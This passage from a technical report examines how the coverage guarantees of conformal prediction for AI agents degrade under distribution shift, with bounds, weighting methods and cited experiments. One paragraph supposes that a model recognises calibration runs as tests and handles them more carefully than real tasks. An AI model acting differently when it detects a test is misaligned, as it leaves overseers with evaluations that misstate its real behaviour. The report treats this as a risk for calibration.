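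The gap between people and simulators also varies with the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The set included three tasks for each possible number of successes in five simulated runs, from zero to five. With American participants, the agent (GPT-4o) succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks that had succeeded in three of the five.

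Selection explains part of the first figure. An agent that completes a task one time in seven will still fail it five times in a row nearly half the time, so some tasks that looked impossible were only hard. Selection can't easily explain the fall from 60 to 39 percent, because the average retail task succeeded more than 60 percent of the time in simulation, and regression to the mean would tend to raise the success rate of these tasks. The exact numbers are unreliable with only three tasks at each level, but a developer could not correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed number of points.

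The agent's success rate also varied between users. It succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants over 55, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although the second group had only 22 people. Seshadri and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between countries. The success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, it rose from 67.0 to 75.9 percent when one version of Claude Sonnet replaced another.

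Simulation can also change which outcomes count as correct. In Zhou and colleagues' data, people rated as successful 70.6 percent of the runs that the program had marked as failures. They rated a third of the runs it had marked as successes as failed or only partly successful. Some of these people may have overlooked a breach of the airline's rules, and the program may have rejected acceptable solutions. Either way, a company that calibrates on the program's labels has no guarantee about what its customers would call correct.

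In both studies, people played customers with invented problems, and each study held the agent fixed. People with their own money at stake might be more careful or less patient, so the gap between simulation and real deployment could be larger or smaller than these figures.

### Frozen and live websites

Developers of web agents often test on saved or self-hosted copies of websites, because a copy gives the same results every time. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) points out that on saved pages an agent can only follow the recorded path. Calibration runs on such pages therefore leave out any other path an agent might take.

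The correct path through a live site can also change. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier project, WebCanvas, which found that 12 percent of the tasks it sampled from the Mind2Web benchmark expired within a year. An expired task is like the office agent's request to move a call after the calendar revision, in that the wording is the same but the recorded answer is now wrong or impossible.

Direct comparisons are rare. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of tedious browsing tasks on self-hosted sites, includes a check on 70 tasks from real websites.

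| Model | Self-hosted sites | Real sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

The real-site tasks were a separate set, so they may have been harder, and many real sites block automated visitors. With 70 tasks, the standard error on GPT-5's 31.4 percent is about 5.5 points. The two stronger models did worse on real sites by more than sampling error would easily explain, but the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from the sites being real.

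*WAREX* (2025) avoids the problem of mismatched tasks by keeping the tasks of three existing benchmarks and adding realistic failures. Most benchmarks assume a stable network and websites that always work. Agents that performed strongly under the default settings did much worse when failures were added. The failures change what the agent sees while it pursues the same goal, so runs recorded on a perfect network would not be exchangeable with runs on an ordinary one.

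*TimeWarp* (2026) gives reasons why better evidence is hard to collect. Websites change over months, so a researcher would have to keep repeating the same experiment over that time. The data behind a site also change, which makes the reference answers unreliable. Tests that screen out bots interfere with automated trials. Any company that wanted to keep a web agent's calibration set up to date would face the same obstacles.

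### New models, and models that recognise a test

The τ-bench paper of June 2024 used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seshadri and colleagues considered using the same model but found that its provider had retired it in October 2025, sixteen months after the τ-bench paper. An agent built on it would have needed a new model and a new threshold by then.

The new threshold can differ considerably from the old one. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) gives each combination of system and task a reliability level. The method asks the system each question several times, takes the most frequent answer and has a person mark it right or wrong. With $n$ questions, the reliability level is the number of right answers divided by $n+1$. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6 percent and the smaller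 GPT-4.1-nano reached 89.8 percent. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, GPT-4.1-nano reached only 66.5 percent.

Mouzouni computed each number on its own task, so no guarantee failed. If someone reused a certificate for a different model or task, replacing the larger model with the smaller on school mathematics would mean a drop of about 5 points, and moving the smaller model to exam questions would mean a drop of about 23. These systems answered single questions and did not use tools.

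A newer model can also appear more accurate on old calibration tasks than it is on new ones. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o partly because it was released before τ-bench, whereas later models may have been trained on the benchmark's tasks. If a model has memorized the answers to its calibration tasks, the calibration scores and the threshold will be too low, and the prediction sets will miss the correct action too often on tasks it hasn't seen. Recomputing the threshold after an update, which seemed easy for the office agent, works only if the old requests are not in the new model's training data.

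The same thing can happen when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Calibration runs often show signs of being tests, such as invented customers, tidy databases and requests with exactly one right answer, and some models remark in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test. If a model handles such tasks more carefully than real ones, its scores will be distributed differently in calibration and deployment. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and every score is 0.05 higher on real tasks. Then the agent loses coverage on each task whose score would have been between 0.05 and 0.10 in a test. More calibration runs of the same kind would not help, because they would also look like tests. Replaying recorded requests from real customers would remove some of the signs, but others would remain, such as bookings that never reach a real airline.

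Other agents can also shift the scores. In Hu and Su's experiments (*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, 2026), coverage fell from 90 to 74 percent when models also saw other agents' wrong answers.

### How much coverage can a shift cost?

The loss has a limit that depends on how different calibration and deployment are. Let $P$ be the distribution of the correct action's score on a calibration task and $Q$ its distribution on a task in deployment. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any one event:

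$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any fixed number $t$, "the score is at most $t$" is one such event, so

$$Q(S \le t) \ge P(S \le t) - d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

The threshold depends only on the calibration tasks. If these are independent draws and the new task is independent of them, we can put the threshold in place of $t$ and average over all the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. The rank argument says that the first term on the right then averages at least $1-\alpha$. Hence

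$$\text{coverage in deployment} \ge 1 - \alpha - d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

Suppose that in October 20 percent of the office agent's tasks need a new invoicing tool, which no calibration task used, and that the prediction set contains the correct action for half of them. The other 80 percent are like the tasks in March. Coverage is then

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.82.$$

The probability that a task needs the invoicing tool was 0 in March and is 0.2 now. No other event's probability has changed by more, so the distance between the two distributions of tasks is 0.2 and the lower bound on coverage is $0.90 - 0.20$, or 70 percent. If the agent covered none of the tasks that need the new tool but still covered 90 percent of the others, coverage would be 72 percent. The bound is 2 points lower because the new tasks may have displaced only tasks that the agent used to cover.

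A company can apply this version of the bound without labelling anything, since it can tell from its logs which tasks used the new tool. But it has to assume that the remaining tasks have stayed the same. A tool revision that changes the correct action for 12 percent of tasks could lower coverage from 90 to 78 percent, and the company couldn't detect this from the requests.

The distance measures how much the tasks have changed but not whether they have become easier or harder. If the new tasks are easier, coverage goes up, but the bound is as pessimistic as it would be for harder tasks at the same distance.

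### When the calibration tasks also differ from each other

The argument so far needs independent calibration tasks from one distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, dropped this condition. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence, the $n$ calibration tasks followed by the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence after the new task and the $i$-th calibration task have changed places. Then

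$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

The $w_i$ are weights between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. The ordinary method sets them all to 1, and the loss is then at most the sum of the distances divided by $n+1$. If the data are exchangeable, a swap does not change their joint distribution, so every distance is 0 and the bound reduces to the usual guarantee.

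The bound makes no assumption about how the tasks depend on each other. It requires only that swapping the new task with one old task be hard to detect, which is weaker than requiring the whole sequence to be nearly exchangeable. Barber and colleagues give the example of a noisy series that drifts over time. Swapping two points in the series may be almost undetectable, even though a complete shuffle would be obvious.

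For independent tasks, $d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)$ is at most $2d - d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the $i$-th task's distribution and the new task's. Suppose the office agent's requests drift steadily, so that each request's distribution is 0.001 away from the next one's. A single step is too small to detect, but the oldest of 99 calibration tasks may be 0.099 away from the new task, and adding up the terms gives a possible loss of almost 10 percentage points of coverage.

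The more general bound can be looser. With the invoicing tool, where every calibration task is at distance 0.2 from the new one, it allows a loss of about 36 points, compared with 20 under the simpler argument. The general bound is more useful when the calibration tasks differ from one another, as they do under drift.

Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version of the bound that uses the distance between scores instead of tasks. The finance and legal requests from earlier in the report are easy to tell apart by reading them, so the distance between the requests is close to 1 and the first bound guarantees nothing. Their scores differ only in that the legal ones run up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the distance between the scores is $0.2/1.2$, or about 0.17. This gives a bound of 73 percent, compared with true coverage of 75 percent.

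The effect on coverage therefore depends on how far the shift moves the correct action's score, and a change of wording that leaves the model's scores the same doesn't reduce coverage. The company can't measure that change in score without knowing the correct actions for a sample of deployed tasks. If it knew them, it could count how often the prediction sets contained them and wouldn't need the bound.

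### From school mathematics to graduate science

Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, measured how coverage changes as tasks become less like those used for calibration. C-GRPO is a training method for language models that uses prediction sets to decide how many answers to sample for each question. The score depends on how often the correct answer appears among the samples. They trained and calibrated a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) on GSM8K, with a coverage target of 88 percent, then applied the same threshold to harder sets of questions.

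| Test questions | Estimated distance | Target minus distance | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.00 | 88% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 82% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500, mixed mathematics | 0.15 | 73% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 0.29 | 59% | 70.4% |

(Fayyazi and colleagues subtract a further half a point in their own bound, which the rank argument makes unnecessary.)

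Coverage fell by about 4 percentage points when the model moved from school mathematics to algebra and by about 17 when it moved to graduate science. The test sets had 200 to 400 questions, which gives the 17-point fall a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so it is too large to be sampling error. The calibration results alone would have led someone to expect coverage of about 88 percent throughout.

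The table is also weak support for the paper's bound. The paper cites it as support because measured coverage stayed above the predicted minimum, but Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distance from only a few features of the questions: how often the model solved them, how much the length of its responses varied and how many words they shared with the calibration questions. Summarizing data can hide differences but can't add any, so this estimate may be well below the true distance. A reader could tell a graduate science question from a school mathematics problem almost every time, which puts the distance between the questions themselves near 1. The fall in coverage implies that the distance between the scores was at least about 0.17 for graduate science, and the table gives no upper limit on it.

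This was also a test of question answering, not of agents at work. However, the fixed whole-run threshold for Opoku and Banahene's tool-using agent also missed its target once the tasks became harder.

### From one network to another

Li ran a harsher test on the security agent's first stage, which sorts traffic into five categories. Li fine-tuned and calibrated each of the six models on one dataset, then used it with the same threshold to classify 2,000 records from the other. Li did this in both directions, which gave twelve combinations of model and direction.

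In all twelve, the prediction sets missed the correct category every time. In its original setting, the same stage had missed it in 3 to 5 percent of cases.

The models' accuracy, meaning how often the most probable category was correct, ranged from 0.6 to 78 percent. Even a model with 78 percent accuracy, which classified about 1,560 of the 2,000 records correctly, produced prediction sets that never contained the right answer.

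This happened because the fine-tuned models were almost certain of nearly every answer on familiar traffic, which made the calibration scores tiny and put the thresholds close to zero. One of the largest models had a threshold of about 0.012, so its sets included only categories with a probability of at least 0.988. On the unfamiliar traffic, the highest probability it gave to a correct category in 2,000 attempts was 0.866, so a moderate loss of confidence was enough to reduce coverage from about 95 percent to zero.

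Such a result requires a large change of environment and a very confident model, so it is a poor guide to the typical loss of coverage. It does show that good performance on the calibration tasks doesn't protect coverage in a new environment. The more certain a model is on its calibration tasks, the lower its threshold, and the less confidence it can lose before the correct answers drop out of its prediction sets.

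### Asking too often or acting wrongly

The security agent's failure would have done less harm than might be expected from its 100 percent miscoverage, because between 96 and 100 percent of the prediction sets were empty. Under the ask-for-help rule, the agent would have sent nearly all the traffic to an analyst. The analyst would have been overwhelmed, but would have known at once that something was wrong.

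The nonempty sets matter more. In the combination with the fewest empty sets, about 4 percent of the sets, or some 86 records, were not empty. The threshold there was so close to zero that only one category could reach the required probability, so each of these sets held exactly one category, the wrong one, and the agent would have acted on it.

When a set misses the correct action, it may be empty, hold several wrong actions, or hold a single wrong action. The agent asks in the first two cases and acts in the last. Neither coverage nor the total variation bound distinguishes between these cases. The bound still limits how often the agent acts wrongly on its own, to at most $\alpha + d_{TV}$ of all tasks, because every such error is a miss. In the invoicing tool example, the 180 misses in 1,000 tasks could lead to 180 extra questions, 180 wrong actions, or any mixture of the two.

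Which form is more likely depends partly on the threshold $\hat q$. If the model divides its probability among $m$ candidate actions, the most probable one has a probability of at least $1/m$, so the set can't be empty when $\hat q \ge 1 - 1/m$. The office agent keeps any action with a probability of at least 0.17. With five candidates, at least one always has a probability of 0.20 or more, so the set is never empty, however strange the request. If the set leaves out the right action, the agent either offers the user a list of wrong actions or carries out a wrong one. When $\hat q$ is below 0.5, an action needs a probability above 0.5 to qualify, so the set holds at most one. If the model is too unsure for any action to qualify, the set is empty and the agent asks for help.

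It also depends on whether the model loses confidence. Language models often do when the wording is vague or the subject is unfamiliar, although the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were overconfident in most conditions. The revised calendar tool is less likely to lower the model's confidence, because neither the request nor what the model learned in training has changed. If the prompt doesn't mention the revision, the model gives 0.95 to editing the event, as it did in March. The prediction set contains only that action, so the agent takes it.

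Li points out that miscoverage can't be observed without the correct answers, but the share of tasks on which an agent asks for help can be. Monitoring set sizes would have revealed the security agent's empty sets within minutes. With the calendar tool, the sets look the same as before and the agent asks for help no more often, so the first sign of trouble would be guests arriving at the old time.

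## Can weighting the calibration data restore the guarantee?

When the sales department started to use the office agent, only the mix of requests changed, so the old calibration tasks are still good evidence. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed that weighting these tasks can restore the guarantee. The company has to know how the mix has changed, but it doesn't have to label any new tasks.

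### Weighting tasks by how common they have become

Each calibration task gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio of its request,

$$w(x) = \frac{\tilde p(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of request $x$ at the time of calibration and $\tilde p(x)$ its probability in deployment. A request that has become five times as common counts five times as much.

Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration tasks concern spreadsheets and 9 concern email, which was the true mix in March. Now half of the deployed tasks concern email, but the requests within each kind are the same as before. Each calibration task's weight is the current share of its kind divided by the March share, which gives 0.55 for spreadsheet tasks (1/2 divided by 10/11) and 5.5 for email tasks (1/2 divided by 1/11). If the old threshold covers 94 percent of spreadsheet tasks and 50 percent of email tasks, its overall coverage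 has fallen from 90 percent in March to 72 percent now.

The weighted threshold is the score at or below which 90 percent of the total weight lies, instead of 90 percent of the tasks. The new task counts towards the total too, but nobody knows the score of its correct action, so the method places its weight at infinity. For a new request $x$, the shares of the $i$-th calibration task and of the new task are

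$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1}(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)},$$

and the threshold $\hat q(x)$ is the smallest calibration score at which the shares of the calibration tasks at or below it reach $1-\alpha$. If they never reach it, the threshold is infinite.

In the example, weighting makes the threshold depend on the request. The calibration weights add up to 99. A new email task adds 5.5, so it holds 5.5/104.5, or 5.3 percent, of the total weight. Only 10 percent of the weight may lie above the threshold, and the new task's share counts toward that, which leaves 4.7 percent for the calibration tasks. Each calibration email task holds 5.3 percent, so the threshold must be at least as high as the highest of the nine email scores. A new spreadsheet task holds only 0.55 percent of the total weight, so its threshold can leave one email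 score above it.

If the company calibrated on the nine email tasks alone, its threshold would also be the highest email score, so weighting has no advantage for email. Weighting is more useful when the mix of tasks changes gradually across many features and there are no distinct groups to calibrate separately.

Uneven weights also waste data. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size,

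$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size here is $99^2/299.5$, or about 33. The threshold from the 99 weighted tasks is therefore about as unstable as one from 33 equally weighted tasks. True coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 3 if all 99 tasks had equal weight.

### Why the proof still works

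Suppose we know all 100 tasks and their correct actions, but not which task is the new one. If the tasks are exchangeable, each has probability 1/100 of being the new one.

Now suppose that the tasks are independent and that the new one comes from the deployed mix. If task $i$ is the new one, the probability of the pile is $\tilde p(z_i)$ times the product of $p(z_j)$ over the other 99 tasks, where $z$ stands for a request together with its correct action. Since the correct action for a given request has the same distribution in both periods, that part cancels, and $\tilde p(z_i)/p(z_i) = w(x_i)$. The probability of the pile is therefore $w(x_i)$ times a product over all 100 tasks, which is the same whichever task is new. Hence task $i$ is the new one with probability

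$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{100} w(x_j)}.$$

The new score is therefore a weighted draw from the 100 scores, and it falls at or below their weighted 90 percent point with probability at least 90 percent. Replacing the new score with infinity when calculating that point doesn't change whether the actual score falls at or below it, so the company can compute the threshold without knowing the new score.

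Tibshirani and colleagues call data with this property weighted exchangeable. The ordinary method has a useful upper limit on coverage, but they can't give one for the weighted method because one heavily weighted task can push the threshold much higher. The weights need to be right only up to a constant factor, which cancels when they are converted to shares.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, each described by five features. In each of 5,000 random splits, the test data were resampled so that some values of two features became more common. With a target of 90 percent, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent of the resampled cases, and the weighted version with the true weights covered 90.8 percent. The weighted version's coverage varied more from split to split, and its smaller effective sample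 size explained nearly all of the extra variation. The ordinary method had almost the same spread on unshifted data when the number of calibration points was cut to that effective sample size.

### Estimating the weights

A company seldom knows the true likelihood ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to tell deployed inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives input $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$ of coming from deployment, then $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$ is proportional to the estimated weight. Training the classifier requires only requests, which are plentiful in a deployed agent's logs, and not the correct actions for them. Two different classifiers each gave average coverage of 91.0 percent in the wing experiment.

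The wing data had five numerical features, while an office request is free text that may come with attachments and a conversation history. A likelihood ratio is much harder to estimate for such inputs. The company can avoid the problem if it knows that only the distribution of one simple variable has changed, such as the department making the request, and that requests within each department have stayed the same. The likelihood ratio of the whole request then equals that of the department, which the company can estimate by counting requests from each department. But this is a further assumption, and it would fail if a sales team started asking for something new.

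Errors in the weights can lower coverage. If the company estimates the weights from separate data, the method guarantees 90 percent coverage for the mix of tasks that those weights imply. Coverage on the true mix can fall below that by at most the total variation distance between the two mixes. If the company believes that 40 percent of deployed tasks concern email when the true figure is 50, that distance is 0.1 and coverage could be as low as 80 percent. Barber and colleagues point out that the weighted method can lose its guarantee even when the data are exchangeable, since estimated weights may correct for a shift that never happened. This did little harm in the wing experiment. Without a shift, weights from one classifier gave almost the same results as no weights, and weights from the other gave slightly more variable results.

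The proof also requires the deployed mix to be fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) stresses that in standard covariate shift, the test distribution cannot depend on which calibration data were drawn. An agent that learns from its calibration runs violates this condition, although its owner can sometimes compute weights from the agent's policy.

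### A tool that calibration never saw

No calibration task used the new invoicing tool, so $p(x)$ is zero for the tasks that need it and the likelihood ratio has no finite value. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that every kind of deployed task had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. If the company treats the weight as infinite, all the weight falls on the invoicing task being evaluated, so the threshold is infinite and the agent always asks.

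The same thing happens when the calibration set has some tasks of a given kind, but too few. If only four of the 99 tasks concerned email, each would have a weight of about 12.4. A new email task would then carry 11.1 percent of the total weight, more than the 10 percent allowance, so the agent would ask about every email. With five email tasks, the share would be 9.1 percent and the threshold would be finite.

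Always asking is reasonable when there is no evidence, but some implementations cap the weights, which hides the lack of evidence. In the wing experiment, one of the two classifiers gave some inputs, about 2 percent, a probability of 1 of coming from the test data, which made their weights infinite. To avoid numerical trouble, Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight could exceed 99. Suppose a company does this with 2,000 calibration tasks whose weights are all about 1. A new task that needs the invoicing tool then gets a weight of 99, which is 99/2,099, or 4.7 percent, of the total. The threshold is finite, so the agent may act without asking, based on 2,000 tasks that never involved the tool.

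### Changes that leave the requests alone

These weights do not correct for the new language model or the revised calendar tool. In both cases the agent receives the same requests in the same proportions as before, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the threshold does not change. A classifier that compares requests from before and after the change would find no difference between them.

A classifier that also takes the prompt as input might use the tool's new description to separate the two periods perfectly. It would then give the deployed tasks infinite weights, so the agent would ask about everything. That is safer than giving them a weight of 1, but the company would still have no usable threshold.

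### Giving recent tasks more weight

The bound by Barber and colleagues needs no likelihood ratio, because the user fixes the weights beforehand. The obvious choice is to favour recent tasks, for instance by giving the task $k$ places before the new one a weight of $\rho^k$, for some $\rho$ below 1, and the new task a weight of 1. The user hopes that the oldest tasks, which get the smallest weights, are also the ones that differ most from the new task.

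For the office agent whose requests drift by 0.001 at each step, the bound on lost coverage was almost 10 percentage points with equal weights. Setting $\rho = 0.95$ lowers the bound to about 3.6 points but also reduces the effective sample size from 99 to about 39. Smaller weights would lower the bound further, but if every weight is zero, the new task has all the weight and the agent always asks.

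Barber and colleagues tested weighting on real data by predicting how much electricity two Australian states transferred between them, using 3,444 time points over two and a half years. The target coverage was 90 percent. Equal weights gave 85.2 percent, and weights with $\rho = 0.99$ gave 89.0 percent with prediction intervals about 7 percent wider. They then gave recent data more weight in fitting the model too, which did more to make the predictions useful than changing the threshold had. Coverage was 89.3 percent, and the intervals were narrower than with equal weights.

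Fixed weights can handle a revised tool or a new language model because they don't depend on what changed, but the company has to keep labelling tasks after the change. If the tool changed $k$ labelled tasks ago and nothing has changed since, the loss of coverage is at most $\rho^k$. Right after the change, this bound is 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. For $\rho = 0.95$, it falls to 36 points after 20 labelled tasks and about 8 after 50.

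### Similar runs and the drift margin

ToolChain-CRC, the whole-run method of Opoku and Banahene, gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. It describes each run by features $z$ that cover the request, the evidence retrieved, the tool calls and the response. The weight of run $i$ is proportional to $\exp(-d(z_i, z_t)/h)$, where $d$ is the distance between its features and those of the current runs, $z_t$, and $h$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

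Similarity alone can't support a guarantee, so their drift theorem assumes that runs with similar features have similar risk. Formally, the risk under current conditions differs from the weighted calibration risk by at most $L \cdot W_1$. Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution of features into the other, and $L$ is the most that risk can change per unit of distance. With high probability, the true risk is then at most $\alpha + L W_1$, provided that the weighted calibration risk is at most $\alpha - \epsilon$, with

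$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

In this formula $m$ is the number of candidate thresholds and $\delta$ the allowed chance that the bound fails.

In their benchmark with public passages, the full method accepted failed runs on 5.5 percent of tasks, against a target of 8 percent. The effective sample size averaged about 321. With that sample size, 100 candidate thresholds and $\delta = 0.1$, the subtracted $\epsilon$ is about 10 points. That is more than the entire target, so even a rule that accepts nothing would fail the theorem's condition. At those settings, the 5.5 percent is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't explain.

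Opoku and Banahene estimated a drift margin on another simulated stream of tasks, adding an estimate of $L W_1$ to $\epsilon$. After the shift, the median margin was 67.5 percentage points, while the target risk was again 8 percent. The agent accepted failed runs on 0.3 percent of tasks but intervened on 97.7 percent. An agent that intervenes that often would have a low accepted risk under almost any theory. Opoku and Banahene treat the margin as a warning that the calibration runs no longer support strong claims. They add that no method can certify the same risk after a shift without some assumption linking old data to new.

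It is hard to tell how much the weights contribute on their own. In a separate comparison of the method's components, whole-run calibration without weights already had a risk of 0.4 percent. Adding similarity weights reduced the risk to 0.3 percent and raised the intervention rate from 87.0 to 88.2 percent.

### Preparing for the worst shift within a limit

A company can also leave the calibration tasks unweighted and raise the threshold enough to cover every shift up to a certain size. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several versions of this idea, which differ in how they measure the distance $r$ between the calibration scores and the deployed scores.

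If $r$ is the total variation distance, the company can raise its target from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha+r$. With 99 tasks and a target of 90 percent, protecting against a shift of 0.05 means using the 95th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 90th, and protecting against 0.09 means using the highest. At 0.10 the threshold is infinite, so a company that tolerates a 10 percent error rate can't use this method to protect against a shift that might affect 10 percent of its tasks.

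If $r$ instead limits how far any score can move, the company adds $r$ to the threshold. This is one of the few methods that suit a score shift. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.15 would restore coverage for the model that scored every real task 0.05 worse than a test task.

Both versions require someone to supply $r$. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know $r$ without prior knowledge, and suggest estimating it from a few deployed cases with known outcomes. An estimate from a few cases is uncertain, and if the company had more, it could recalibrate on those cases instead.

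### Generating calibration data for current conditions

Rahaman and colleagues first correct for the shift, then use the worst-case margin only to cover the remaining error. They study a simulated vehicle that has to avoid two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. They assume that the shift depends on something the vehicle can observe, which in their experiment is the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. A generative model, trained on data from several environments, produces artificial nonconformity scores for the observed speed. The vehicle calibrates on those scores and adds the margin to cover the generator's errors.

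The experiments used ten environments with increasingly large shifts. The generator was trained on every second one and tested on all ten. The versions that added a margin to the artificial scores met the 90 percent coverage target in every environment and avoided nearly all collisions. In tests where the vehicle planned its route once and didn't correct it, both a fixed calibration set and artificial scores without a margin led to safety violations. Each planning step took less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 artificial scores, compared with 42 milliseconds without them.

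Four of the five unseen environments lay between two that the generator had seen, so it mostly had to interpolate. To use this approach, an office agent would need a comparable variable, such as the failure rate of its tools, and labelled runs at several values of it. Such a generator could not cover a tool that behaves unlike anything in past environments.

### Labelling tasks from the new population

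In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split a small set of labelled cases from the population where the model now works. They use one part to train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the old model's answer is right, and the other part to set the threshold. The two models' outputs are simple to combine when there are only two possible answers. If the audit model gives the old model's answer a 70 percent chance of being right, that answer gets a probability of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3.

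They tested this with 200 to 5,000 labelled cases on artificial data and with 200 to 2,000 on images of tissue that may contain tumours, where 10 percent of the images came from a hospital that the old model had never seen. Overall coverage met the 90 percent target throughout, both with the audit model and with ordinary conformal prediction. The fresh labels restored the guarantee, because every method calibrated on the new cases. Ordinary conformal prediction still covered too few of the cases on which the old model was unreliable. Adding the audit model covered more of them without making the prediction sets much larger on average.

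A second version adds separate guarantees for reliable and unreliable cases, which weaken when the audit model misclassifies cases. Errors lower a group's coverage by at most $(1+\alpha)$ times the share of all cases misclassified, divided by the group's share of all cases. If a fifth of cases are unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 2 percent of all cases, guaranteed coverage of the unreliable ones falls from 90 to 79 percent.

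The "unknown distribution shift" in the title is the shift from the old model's training data to the new population. The labelled cases must still be exchangeable with future cases, so the company would lose the guarantee again if the tool were revised the following month.

### Is any of these repairs free of assumptions?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, thinks no method can give valid coverage under a shift without additional assumptions. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, she lists the belief that newer methods do this among the misunderstandings she has found in medical papers. Even the method she thinks assumes the least, by Gibbs and colleagues, requires the user to choose a class of functions that covers the relevant shifts. Zhou and colleagues build their group guarantees on that method, using the audit model's predictions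 to define the class.

The methods above bear her out, though they ask for quite different things.

| Method | What the user must supply | After the calendar tool changes |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio weights | How much more common each kind of task has become | No correction |
| Fixed weights | A sound guess about which labelled tasks resemble the next one | Recovers as new labels come in |
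| Similarity weights | Features for which similar runs have similar risk | Works only if the features reflect the change |
| Worst-case margin | A limit on the size of the shift | Works if the change is within the limit |
| Artificial scores | An observed variable that determines the shift, and data at several of its values | Works if past data include similar changes |
| Audited prediction | Labelled tasks from the new population | Works once those tasks are labelled |

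With fixed weights, the coverage bound holds for any data, but it is 90 percent minus an unknown amount. A company that wants an actual number has to assume something about that amount. Audited prediction comes closest to working without knowledge of the shift, but it requires labels.

No cleverer method could escape the objection. Suppose the new invoicing tool offers five possible actions, and imagine five worlds, each with a different action that is always correct. The calibration data from before the tool existed are the same in all five worlds, so the agent builds its prediction set the same way in each. To have 90 percent coverage in every world, the set must include each of the five actions at least 90 percent of the time, so it must contain at least 4.5 actions on average. That average is possible only if the set contains a single action at most one time in eight. An agent that acts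 alone more often than that on invoicing tasks is assuming that the new tool resembles the old ones.

The assumption may well be true, and Hullman warns against dismissing all of conformal prediction because its simplest form fails under a shift. A reader who works with health insurance claims replied that coverage had stayed very good over long periods, even during Covid, which the reader had expected to disrupt it.

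## What if the agent's own policy changes after calibration?

The company had to estimate how the sales department changed the mix of requests, but if the agent itself changes, the company may be able to calculate the weights exactly. An agent's policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that it uses to choose actions based on what it has seen. Fine-tuning the model or rewriting the prompt changes the policy, so the agent takes some actions more often than in the calibration runs. Suppose nothing else changes, so the same requests arrive and any given action works as often as before.

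Suppose the office agent can move a call either by editing the event or by canceling it and creating a replacement. In 100 recorded runs, the old version made 80 edits, of which 4 failed, and 20 replacements, of which 3 failed, so its failure rate was 7 percent. A newly fine-tuned version edits 40 percent of the time and replaces 60 percent of the time, whatever the request. Edits are now half as common and replacements three times as common, so each recorded edit gets a weight of 0.5 and each recorded replacement a weight of 3. The weighted number of failures is $0.5 \times 4 + 3 \times 3 = 11$, so without running the new version, the company can expect it to fail about 11 percent of the time.

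In general, for a request $X$, an action $A$ and a loss $\ell$,

$$E_{\pi_1}[\ell(X,A)] = E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_1(A \mid X)}{\pi_0(A \mid X)}\,\ell(X,A)\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $\pi_1$ the new one. The probability of each request and the chance that each action fails are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The company doesn't need to know why replacements fail more often, only how often each version chooses them.

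### When the calibration runs shape the new policy

Ordinary weighting requires the deployed mix to be fixed in advance, which is no longer true if the company fine-tunes the agent on its calibration runs. A lucky series of replacements in those runs would make the new version replace more often, and would also make replacing look safe in the calibration data.

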